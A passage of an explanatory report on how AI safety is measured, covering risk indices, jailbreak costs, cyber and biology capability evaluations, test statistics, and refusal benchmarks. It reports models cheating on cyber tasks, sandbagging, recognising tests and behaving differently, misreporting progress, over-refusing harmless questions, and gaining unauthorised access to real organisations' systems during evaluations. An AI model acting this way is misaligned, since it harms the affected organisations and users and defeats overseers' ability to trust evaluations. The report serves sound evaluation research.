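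Because the clock is based on judgement, it can reflect things that no benchmark covers, such as a government's decision to put AI into weapons. IMD presents the numbers as a way to highlight trends and prompt discussion, and the clock may work well enough for that. IMD does not claim to predict when uncontrolled AI will arrive. The clock would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model, since it doesn't distinguish one model from another.

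### How often the readings change

Some indices change much more often than others. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) describes a project that scores publicly available models every day on six dimensions: transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. The table compares this schedule with those of the other indices and gives the kind of evidence behind each score.

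| | New readings | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Cloud Security Alliance: RiskRubric** | Daily | Automated assessments of public models |
| **Concordia AI: Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform** | Quarterly reports | Capability and safety benchmarks |
| **Gray Swan: Frontier Hazard Tracker** | With each new release | Its own private benchmarks |
| **FAR.AI: AI Security Leaderboard** | As new models ship (planned) | Automated jailbreak attempts |
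| **Center for AI Safety: Risk Index** | When it tests new models | Six benchmarks |
| **IMD: AI Safety Clock** | After occasional reviews | News, regulation and expert opinion |

Apart from the clock, these are essentially periodic retests, and even daily retesting doesn't show how people actually use the models.

The Center for AI Safety's dashboard comes closest to an exception, with a measure that is not part of its Risk Index. It tracks progress in self-driving cars using a community-run record of how often Tesla's Full Self Driving disengages, which is data from actual use on real roads. Chatbots have no obvious equivalent, because a driver notices when the system disengages, while a user who gets bad medical advice may never realise that anything went wrong.

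Gray Swan also runs competitions in its Arena, where outside contestants deliberately try to break a model's safeguards. These have produced 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. Because the contestants are inventive, a new trick may reach the benchmarks sooner than it would if the company's researchers had to think of it themselves. But the contestants are competing for prizes, so their mix of attacks may be quite different from what fraudsters or bored teenagers try.

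### What comparable scores are good for

The best argument for these indices is that they let people compare models from different developers. FAR.AI points out that developers usually compare a new model's safeguards with its predecessor's. That can show improvement, but not whether either model is well protected. When one organisation runs the same attacks on every model under the same conditions, a buyer can see that one model costs $58 to break and another more than $14,000.

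Comparable scores are especially useful to businesses that run open-weight models themselves, because they can't rely on the developer to filter requests or watch for abuse. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter said these customers want to know that a model has reasonable alignment built in by default. Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable to prompt injection, at 94.3%, so a business that lets it read web pages should add strong protections of its own.

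Repeated scores also reveal trends that testing one model in isolation would miss, such as capability improving faster than safety. Concordia AI's first report found that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were far more capable than other models but only about as safe.

Concordia AI's independence is also an advantage, but a limited one, because it has close links with some Chinese developers. DeepSeek paid for the V4 Pro assessment, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) lists five contributors from Concordia AI and three from the developer Z.AI. Neither link shows that Concordia AI has favoured anyone, and working with developers may be the best way to get them to adopt safeguards. But a sceptical reader would want somebody else to repeat some of the tests.

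Gray Swan also has commercial ties. Its *Latest News* page lists Anthropic and OpenAI as users of its security platform, and models from those two companies took the top seven places for reward hacking. Gray Swan says it funds the public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The other results are also evidence against simple favouritism, since Google did best on prompt injection and the most vulnerable model came from Nvidia, with which Gray Swan is developing 12 new benchmarks.

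Gray Swan offers businesses software that detects prompt injection, so it benefits if they believe that models are vulnerable. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at how strong the test attacks are.

### Worn-out tests and trained-for scores

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that it no longer separates them. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. (Language models did the primary drafting of that report, and the researchers checked the facts.) Two of Concordia AI's cyber tests were already nearing saturation in its first report. Over a year, the top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 for knowledge of cyber attacks and from 55.4 to 91.7 for exploiting software vulnerabilities. If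 a capability test saturates, the index may level off while models continue to become more dangerous.

Builders can deal with saturation by adding harder tests. Sarma and colleagues recommend benchmarks that get new questions every month, programs that generate questions as the test runs, and private question sets under strict access controls. Changing the tests keeps the index useful as a measure of current risk but makes its scores harder to compare over time. Builders can reduce this problem by running the old and new tests on the same models for a while, much as a statistical agency links two versions of a price index. A saturated safety test is less worrying than a saturated capability test, because it may mean that developers have fixed the specific weakness it covers.

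Another objection is that a safety score may mostly measure general ability. The Center for AI Safety's overconfidence test is open to this objection because it compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on hard questions. A model that states 90% confidence and gets 20% right is overconfident by 70 points. If its successor states the same confidence but gets 60% right, the gap shrinks to 30 points. The index would record an improvement in safety, although only the accuracy has changed. The developer could then advertise a gain in general ability as progress on safety.

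Published results suggest that general capability only partly explains safety scores. Gemini 3 Pro led the Center for AI Safety's capability rankings in late 2025 but came ninth on its Risk Index. Concordia AI's finding about reasoning models and the hundredfold spread in price among FAR.AI's four leading models also support this view. These cases rule out a perfect match between capability and safety scores, but they are consistent with a fairly strong correlation. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, came second on capability and first on safety. Index builders can check how closely each safety test correlates with general capability across many models, then drop or adjust the tests that add almost nothing.

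Developers can also train towards a published score, and they can do so by accident if test questions that appear online end up in the training data. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed a benchmark developer who thought that a test prompt remains valid only until someone else has seen it. Keeping questions private helps, and Gray Swan does this with all its benchmark items. But outsiders then can't check whether the questions are any good, and testing a closed model still involves sending the questions to its developer's servers.

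How much this matters depends on what the developer learns from the test. If xAI trained Grok to withstand every attack in FAR.AI's toolkit, its price would go up, and Grok would be safer against anyone using those attacks. That protection would be useful, because many of the toolkit's components came from public forums and code repositories. The score would mislead only if Grok remained just as vulnerable to slightly different attacks. FAR.AI can check for this because it deliberately held some attacks back. If a model blocks the published attacks but falls to the unpublished ones, it has probably learned to resist only the attacks in the test.

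Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers between November 2025 and January 2026. Only one regularly updated his benchmark, and he estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. Updating takes time and money, and they often did not know whether anyone was using their work. The participants said they did not use any published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. One thought companies often publicise safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign.

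The study's five participants were recruited mainly through the researchers' own network, so they can't represent the field. Their benchmarks also covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, where it is hard to agree on the right answer. One participant said that even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm in their specialty. Experts should find it easier to agree on whether a model has exploited a software vulnerability, so the findings may apply less well to Concordia AI's cyber tests than to a benchmark for emotional support.

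The organisations that run indices also have stronger reasons to keep their tests current than a researcher who publishes a benchmark and stops maintaining it. Gray Swan has customers and a steady supply of new attacks, and FAR.AI has promised to update its leaderboard as models and attacks change. The interview findings are more worrying for indices that borrow benchmarks, because if the original author has lost interest, the index builder has to notice that a test is outdated and find a replacement.

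Frequent updates would not fully answer the complaint that these tests are too far from real use. One developer interviewed by Li and colleagues pointed to the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which a test written before the drugs became popular would probably have missed. Industry participants relied instead on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback to keep their evaluations up to date. Companies rarely share those evaluations, so outsiders can't use them to compare models across companies.

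## What a one-off capability evaluation can establish

A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs more detail than an index can give. It may want to know whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon or take over a company's computer network. Evaluators try to find out with a dangerous-capability evaluation, a static test of one version of the model on tasks that stand in for a real attack. Guidance for outside evaluators from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, starts with the objective before moving on to designing and running the test.

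### From a threat to a test

An evaluation's objective comes from a threat model, an account of who might do harm with AI and how. Developers usually work out the threat model with experts in the field, who help turn it into detailed scenarios. How they then test the AI model depends partly on how capable they expect it to be, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the large AI developers that belong to the forum.

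The quickest method is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer considers safe enough. If the new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks, it probably adds little biological risk. If it does better, evaluators can test it on bottleneck skills, which experts think a would-be attacker must have to cause serious harm, such as practical laboratory technique. The most demanding method is to simulate a large part of the attack end to end.

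AISI's simulation "The Last Ones" imitates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI also has dozens of narrow tasks that each test one skill. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on the hardest of these, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But a model can do well on isolated tasks and still fail at a long attack, where most steps depend on earlier ones.

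Thirty-two steps could take an afternoon or a month, so evaluators also need a human baseline, a measure of how people do on the same task. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed experts on just over a third of its narrow tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

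In biology, it is often more useful to compare people with AI to people without it. AISI found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol as a group with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the success rate with AI would be about 34%.

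### Getting the model to do its best

A model may fail a task when given a plain prompt and one attempt, then succeed with a better prompt, access to a command line, or several attempts from which the evaluators keep the best. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques like these improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power.

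The result also depends on how much computing the model may use during the test. Evaluators usually limit this by counting tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have recorded only failures and might have concluded that current AI could not carry out the attack. AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so its result is a lower bound on what it can do.

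More tokens don't always improve a model's score. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) suggests that a plain score is fine when extra spending makes little difference, but that evaluators need a measure that accounts for spending when the difference is large.

Evaluators could also elicit more capability from a model than most criminals would, since few criminals have a research team to get the best out of it. But the token budget for The Last Ones was modest. A full attempt with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, cost roughly $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

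### From a score to a release decision

The simplest score for The Last Ones is the number of attempts that reach the end. AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which distinguishes a model that stalls early from one that nearly finishes. For sets of tasks, it mainly uses a pass rate, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. With ten attempts, a task solved once counts the same as a task solved ten times.

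Pass rates also don't show how the model reached its answer. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that two models with similar pass rates may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress. AISI has also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

A score affects a release only if someone has decided how much capability is too much. Developers set these thresholds in their safety frameworks. One example is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using a biological weapon. A model that reaches a threshold may still be released, but some frameworks then require particular protections, while others require a second assessment of the risk that remains with protections in place.

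OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold for cyber capability. This meant that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI launched Astra after strengthening its protections against harmful cyber actions. It also tightened internal security, for example by isolating the model more strictly and requiring it to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it.

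The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the testing, also found a large increase in capability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one of the company's test suites, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. However, a score of 86 doesn't translate directly into a "Critical" rating, because OpenAI defines that threshold in words. Somebody has to judge whether the test results match the description, and two experts could reasonably disagree about a borderline model.

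### Testing with the safeguards off

A model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to do it. If evaluators count the refusal as a failed attempt, they will underestimate what the model could do for someone who gets past its safeguards. Getting past them can be cheap; FAR.AI's jailbreak of Grok 4.5 cost $58. Evaluators therefore try to measure capability on a version without safeguards, then test the guarded version to find out how well the safeguards work.

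In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should publish evaluation results for their models both with and without safeguards. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests for help with a chemical weapon and counted how often each model complied.

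| | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 70–75% | 50% |
| **o1** | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 55% | Below 15% |
| **Gemini 1.5 Pro** | 45% | Below 15% |

An evaluation of knowledge alone would have treated GPT-4o and o1 alike, although GPT-4o was far more willing to help. o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro would have been grouped together if only compliance were tested, but o1 would probably be more useful to a poisoner if someone stole both models and removed their safeguards. These models are old, and Bowen and colleagues describe the exercise as a proof of concept rather than a formal safety evaluation, but evaluators could make the same two mistakes with any model.

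For open-weight models, the gap between the two tests may be small. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow cyber tasks, and the testers got around this by retrying a few times.

### Three successes in ten attempts

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. The table gives AISI's results for 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic in attempts with budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

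| | Attempts | Completions |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos Preview, later version** | 10 | 6 |
| **Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested** | 10 | 3 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 10 | 3 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 10 | 0 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 10 | 0 |
| **GPT-5.3-Codex** | 5 | 0 |

AISI also gave two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, ten attempts each. On average neither got further than Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025.

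One success would have been enough to show that Mythos Preview can carry out this attack under these conditions. Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. An attacker who made five independent attempts would have about a 30% chance of at least one success if the true rate were at the bottom of that range, 83% if it were 30%, and over 99% if it were at the top.

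Ten attempts are also too few for fine comparisons. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would still produce a gap as large as that between three successes and six about a quarter of the time. Even the gap between three successes and none is not decisive on its own. The average number of steps completed helps because it also includes progress in failed attempts. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

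AISI concludes that, on real networks, Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once somebody has given it access. The simulation has no defenders and doesn't penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. In a real company, the first failed attempt might alert the security team, who would then prevent the other four. The result also doesn't show whether the model would attack anyone unprompted, since the testers told it to.

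Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching them. The later version, also called Mythos Preview, completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

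### What a thousand clean trials can rule out

The hoped-for result of many safety tests is zero failures. A hospital might ask a chatbot 1,000 questions and find no dangerous advice in the answers. The chatbot's true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare fault can easily fail to appear in 1,000 trials.

When a system passes every trial, statisticians can still calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. If the system fails in a share *p* of uses and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

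For 1,000 clean trials the bound is therefore 0.3%. If people use the chatbot 10 million times a day, that allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out 30,000. The hospital would need 30 million clean trials to bring the bound down to one failure a day.

The same reasoning applies to a model that never completes an attack. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts at The Last Ones, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. (The shortcut gives 30%, because it is less accurate for small samples.)

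Independence is a strong assumption because evaluators often run each prompt several times, and a prompt that gets a safe answer once will usually get one again. If each prompt always gave the same result, 50 prompts run 20 times each would provide no more information than 50 trials, and the bound would be about 6%, or 600,000 failures a day. AISI accounts for this when calculating the uncertainty in its narrow-task results by resampling the tasks as well as the repeated runs.

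The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's users write in a language the hospital didn't test, and the chatbot gives a tenth of them dangerous advice. That would be 10,000 failures a day, and the hospital could run a million more trials in the original languages without finding any of them. The assumption is even less realistic for attackers, who look for requests that work instead of choosing at random. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during the test than in real use.

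Weak elicitation can undermine the calculation in the same way. A thousand failed attempts at The Last Ones, each limited to 10 million tokens, would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate. That bound would hold only for attackers who stop at 10 million tokens, and it would be far too low for anyone willing to use more.

### When models outgrow the tasks

Evaluators have the opposite problem when a model passes almost everything. METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete, using over a hundred software tasks and the time human experts take on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance at a task that would take an expert two hours, not that the model itself works for two hours.

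To estimate the horizon, METR runs each model around eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b log t)), where *t* is the human time and *a* and *b* are fitted to the data. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which *b* log *t* equals *a*. METR can estimate it accurately if the model fails many of the longer tasks. If the model passes nearly all of them, many curves fit the results about equally well.

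METR's figures for recent models are much less precise than those for slightly older ones. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4. For Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, the estimate is 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 60.6. The later model's horizon could therefore be anywhere from most of an expert's working day to more than a working week. For Mythos Preview, METR reports only a horizon of at least 16 hours, because it considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks.

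The 80% horizons are much shorter, about 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. They are further below the upper limit of what METR can measure, but they are less useful for judging what an attacker could achieve by retrying until one attempt works.

AISI has a similar problem with its narrow cyber tasks. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. A model that solves all six could still fail up to 39% of similar tasks, by the same calculation as for clean trials. AISI keeps the limit low partly because models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. When it raised the limit to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the leading models' time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so the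 higher estimate depends on extending the curve past the longest task.

Despite this ceiling, a model that solves every eight-hour task has clearly passed a threshold set at eight hours, even if its exact horizon is uncertain. But evaluators can no longer use the tasks to show that a new model lacks a more advanced capability or is no more dangerous than the last one.

Evaluators can add harder tasks without starting over. When METR moved to a new task suite in January, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and the new figures generally fell within the old confidence intervals (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). But harder tasks require more expert time. Setting a single baseline by timing five experts on a 40-hour task takes 200 hours of skilled work. AISI plans to add active defenders to its cyber security simulations. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen,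 Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluators probably need such defenders, but warns that these tests are much more complex to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

### Evidence before the harm

Despite these limits, static tests can provide evidence before anyone gets hurt. It would be irresponsible to release a model and wait to see whether someone used it to take over a hospital's network, but AISI can set the model an equivalent task in a simulation and stop the attempt at any point. Even so, AISI disclosed that AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during an exercise comparing two simulations over 122 runs. Evaluators can improve the isolation of a test network, but they have no such control over the public internet.

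Like the indices, individual tests let evaluators compare models under the same conditions. Reports from actual use rarely allow this, because one model may have more users than another or attract more criminals. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, and found it about as capable as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Company security teams can therefore use a closed model's results to anticipate what attackers may soon be able to download, although AISI cautions that open-weight models may take longer to match the recent jumps in closed models' capabilities.

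The case for testing first is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse, repair a weak filter or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can observe them, and the developer can't take it back. Unless the developer has first offered the model through its own service, tests are the only evidence of the model's behaviour available before the decision to publish. Even evidence from that service would mostly show how people use the model with its safeguards in place.

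That advantage depends on testing early enough. AISI published its results for GLM-5.2 in July, after the model's release, so the results could help defenders prepare but could not affect the decision to release it. AISI was earlier with Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Together with its US counterpart, CAISI, it released a preliminary assessment of the model's cyber capabilities in July, before the end-of-month date the developer had announced for releasing the weights.

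## Faults present at release that tests do not find

A chatbot that passed its release tests may be found three months later to give dangerous medical advice. It may have given the same advice since the first day, in answer to questions the testers had not thought of. This is a coverage failure, and better test questions could have caught it before release. Alternatively, the developer may have loosened a filter in the second month. Release tests could not have caught the effect of this post-deployment change, so the chatbot needed to be checked again afterwards.

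A developer can often find out whether a fault was present at release by keeping a copy of the release version, with its original instructions and filters, and asking it the question that caused the trouble. If the old version gives the same bad advice, the fault was already there. One good answer doesn't show that the fault was absent, because chatbots vary their answers. By the 3/*n* rule for trials with no failures, the developer would need about 3,000 good answers in a row to rule out a fault that appears in more than one answer in a thousand.

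Some cases involve both a fault that tests missed and a change after release. If criminals discover a phrase that switches off a chatbot's refusals, the weakness has existed since release, but the risk rises when they discover it. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the chatbot flatter its users, changed a product already in use, but OpenAI had tested the update beforehand and missed the problem.

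Tests can miss existing faults because the test tasks are too narrow, the faults are too rare, or the model behaves differently when tested.

### Single questions and refusal rates

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. It covers both harmful requests and good-faith requests for something risky, such as the right dose of a drug. Anthropic points out that when a company calls a new model safer than the last one, the claim means only that the model scored better on tests that somebody built.

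Many of those tests count refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score, although a suicidal person may need sympathy and directions to human help. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." Anthropic recommends measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones.

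A model that reliably refuses dangerous requests may also refuse many harmless ones. *RefusalBench*, a test of biology questions, found nine models that refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous requests. On harmless questions, Grok 4.20 refused 3% and Kimi K2.6 refused 91%. The benchmark's main score subtracts the refusal rate on harmless questions from the rate on dangerous ones, which puts Grok above 90 points and Kimi below 10. A test with only dangerous questions would have rated them about equally safe, and a biologist who found Kimi useless might well switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

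Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores both refusing and answering, and includes a test of whether common tricks can overcome a model's refusals. This improves on a plain refusal rate, but a model that balances refusing and answering well may still give bad answers.

Tests that consist of single questions also miss faults that appear only over a whole conversation. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes an example from Anthropic's paper in which a user pretends to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation shows that the user is planning a romance scam. Anthropic therefore grades whole conversations and fails the model if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. This is much stricter than grading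 each reply separately. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, a conversation with ten replies would fail about 18% of the time. The failure rate can be higher in real conversations, because a persistent user builds on whatever the model has already conceded.

Cisco, which sells security products and so has an interest in the results, found that Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1 Fast looked strong on single questions but did much worse when attackers could keep trying over several turns. These longer attacks succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast 88% of the time with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and 43% of the time with it switched on. A customer who read only the second figure and ran the model without reasoning would face about twice the failure rate they expected, even though the model had not changed since release.

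Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, add that attackers can use a model's refusals as hints about what to try next. If the system has a memory, misleading material stored in one conversation may also influence its answers in a later one. Their perspective piece draws on other people's experiments and does not estimate how common these failures are.

Anthropic's remedy is to have one AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, so that the conversation can develop differently each time. This produces far more text than people can read, so evaluators usually need another AI model to grade it. Kumari reports that Anthropic cautions that such a judge may rate a reply containing harmful information as safe because the reply also includes a warning. Anthropic advises checking AI judges against human experts. The simulated user may also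 never try an approach that a real fraudster would think of.

A test can also be too narrow because it leaves out the user. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that red-teaming exercises stop as soon as harmful content appears, without showing whether anybody could use it. They propose testing people with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI, then comparing the results. They measure uplift by dividing the performance of people with the AI by that of people without it.

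Suppose people complete 10% of a task alone, the AI completes 20% alone, and people with the AI complete 40%. People do four times as much with the AI, an uplift of 4, but a test of the AI alone would have shown only half of what they can do together. AISI's virology study made this type of comparison between non-experts working with and without AI. Such studies can take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using them to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then estimating the uplift of minor new versions from benchmarks alone.

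### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

When a fault is too rare to appear in a test, the 3/*n* bound gives only an upper limit on its frequency. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, try to estimate the risk itself in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

Their method relies on the fact that a model may refuse a question 999 times and answer it on the thousandth. They call the chance that a question produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. An ordinary test asks each question once and records a pass or a fail. By measuring the elicitation probability, the researchers can also see how likely the model was to fail on each question it passed.

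Much of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities. Suppose testers try 1,000 questions. The worst has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the tenth-worst, which is roughly what the worst in a batch of 100 would look like, has a 1 in 10,000 chance. A test that asked each question once would very probably record no failures at all. But if we write the two chances as powers of ten, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, the exponent shrank by a quarter when the number of questions grew tenfold. Jones and colleagues assume that it will keep shrinking in the same proportion:

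| Questions asked | Exponent | Estimated chance of a harmful answer to the worst question |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | −4 | 0.01% |
| **1,000** | −3 | 0.1% |
| **10,000** | −2.25 | 0.6% |
| **100,000** | −1.69 | 2.1% |
| **1,000,000** | −1.27 | 5.4% |

The researchers give a question with elicitation probability *p* the score ψ = −log(−log *p*), and the score of the worst question among *n* rises linearly with log *n*. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test, whereas this example used only two. They justify the linear fit with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century.

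Small risks can also add up across many questions that each look safe. If people ask a million questions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts by having a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of these questions to forecast the risk from the worst question in much larger samples, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings, some with only 100 test questions, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the worse error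 for safety because they give the developer false confidence.

A factor of ten is a generous margin, since a forecast of 0.1% counts as accurate if the true value is anywhere from 0.01% to 1%. The average error across the settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Many of these large misses probably involved extremely small probabilities, because the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

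Most of the figures are for the chance that the model produces one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst question would succeed in more than half of attempts.

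They also tested the method on ordinary use by generating 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They forecast the highest probability, across these sets, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would pick a power-seeking or similarly misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were off by an average of five percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

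These experiments used models from 2024 and made forecasts for at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions. A developer going from 1,000 test questions to a billion real ones would need a forecast for a millionfold increase. More importantly, the small and large samples came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their questions in response to the model's answers and ordinary users find new things to ask. Jones and colleagues did not study how accurate their forecasts remain when the questions change in these ways.

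### When the model treats the test as a test

Adding more questions helps little if the model behaves well because it recognises them as a test. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected until after release, but do not estimate how often tests miss them.

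Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that in some scenarios Anthropic's models recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. Anthropic also considers it possible for a model to underperform on a dangerous-capability test because someone instructed it to, or to improve its own chances of deployment.

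Anthropic admits that its methods for measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect. Researchers can count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test, but a model may recognise a test without writing so, and it may also mention the same suspicion in a real conversation. A count from tests is therefore hard to interpret without a comparable count from real use. Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, which researchers have to check separately, for example by removing clues that it is a test and rerunning the task.

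Models can also make the opposite mistake and take a real environment for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread the evidence of this. Behaviour in a mock attack may therefore matter outside the test, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation may do the same things to a real company.

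Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 test transcripts for these incidents and found three. It missed the fourth because it had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan of that larger set had flagged, and found no further cases as severe.

Models also cheat. AISI studied this in July 2026, defining cheating as an action that is outside a task's scope or against its rules and that gives the model a shortcut the task should not allow. Its cyber tasks ask a model to find hidden strings of text inside simulated computer systems. AISI ran five models 475 times each, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the results:

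| | Runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | 14.1% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 12.6% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 11.4% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 9.1% |
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | 7.8% |

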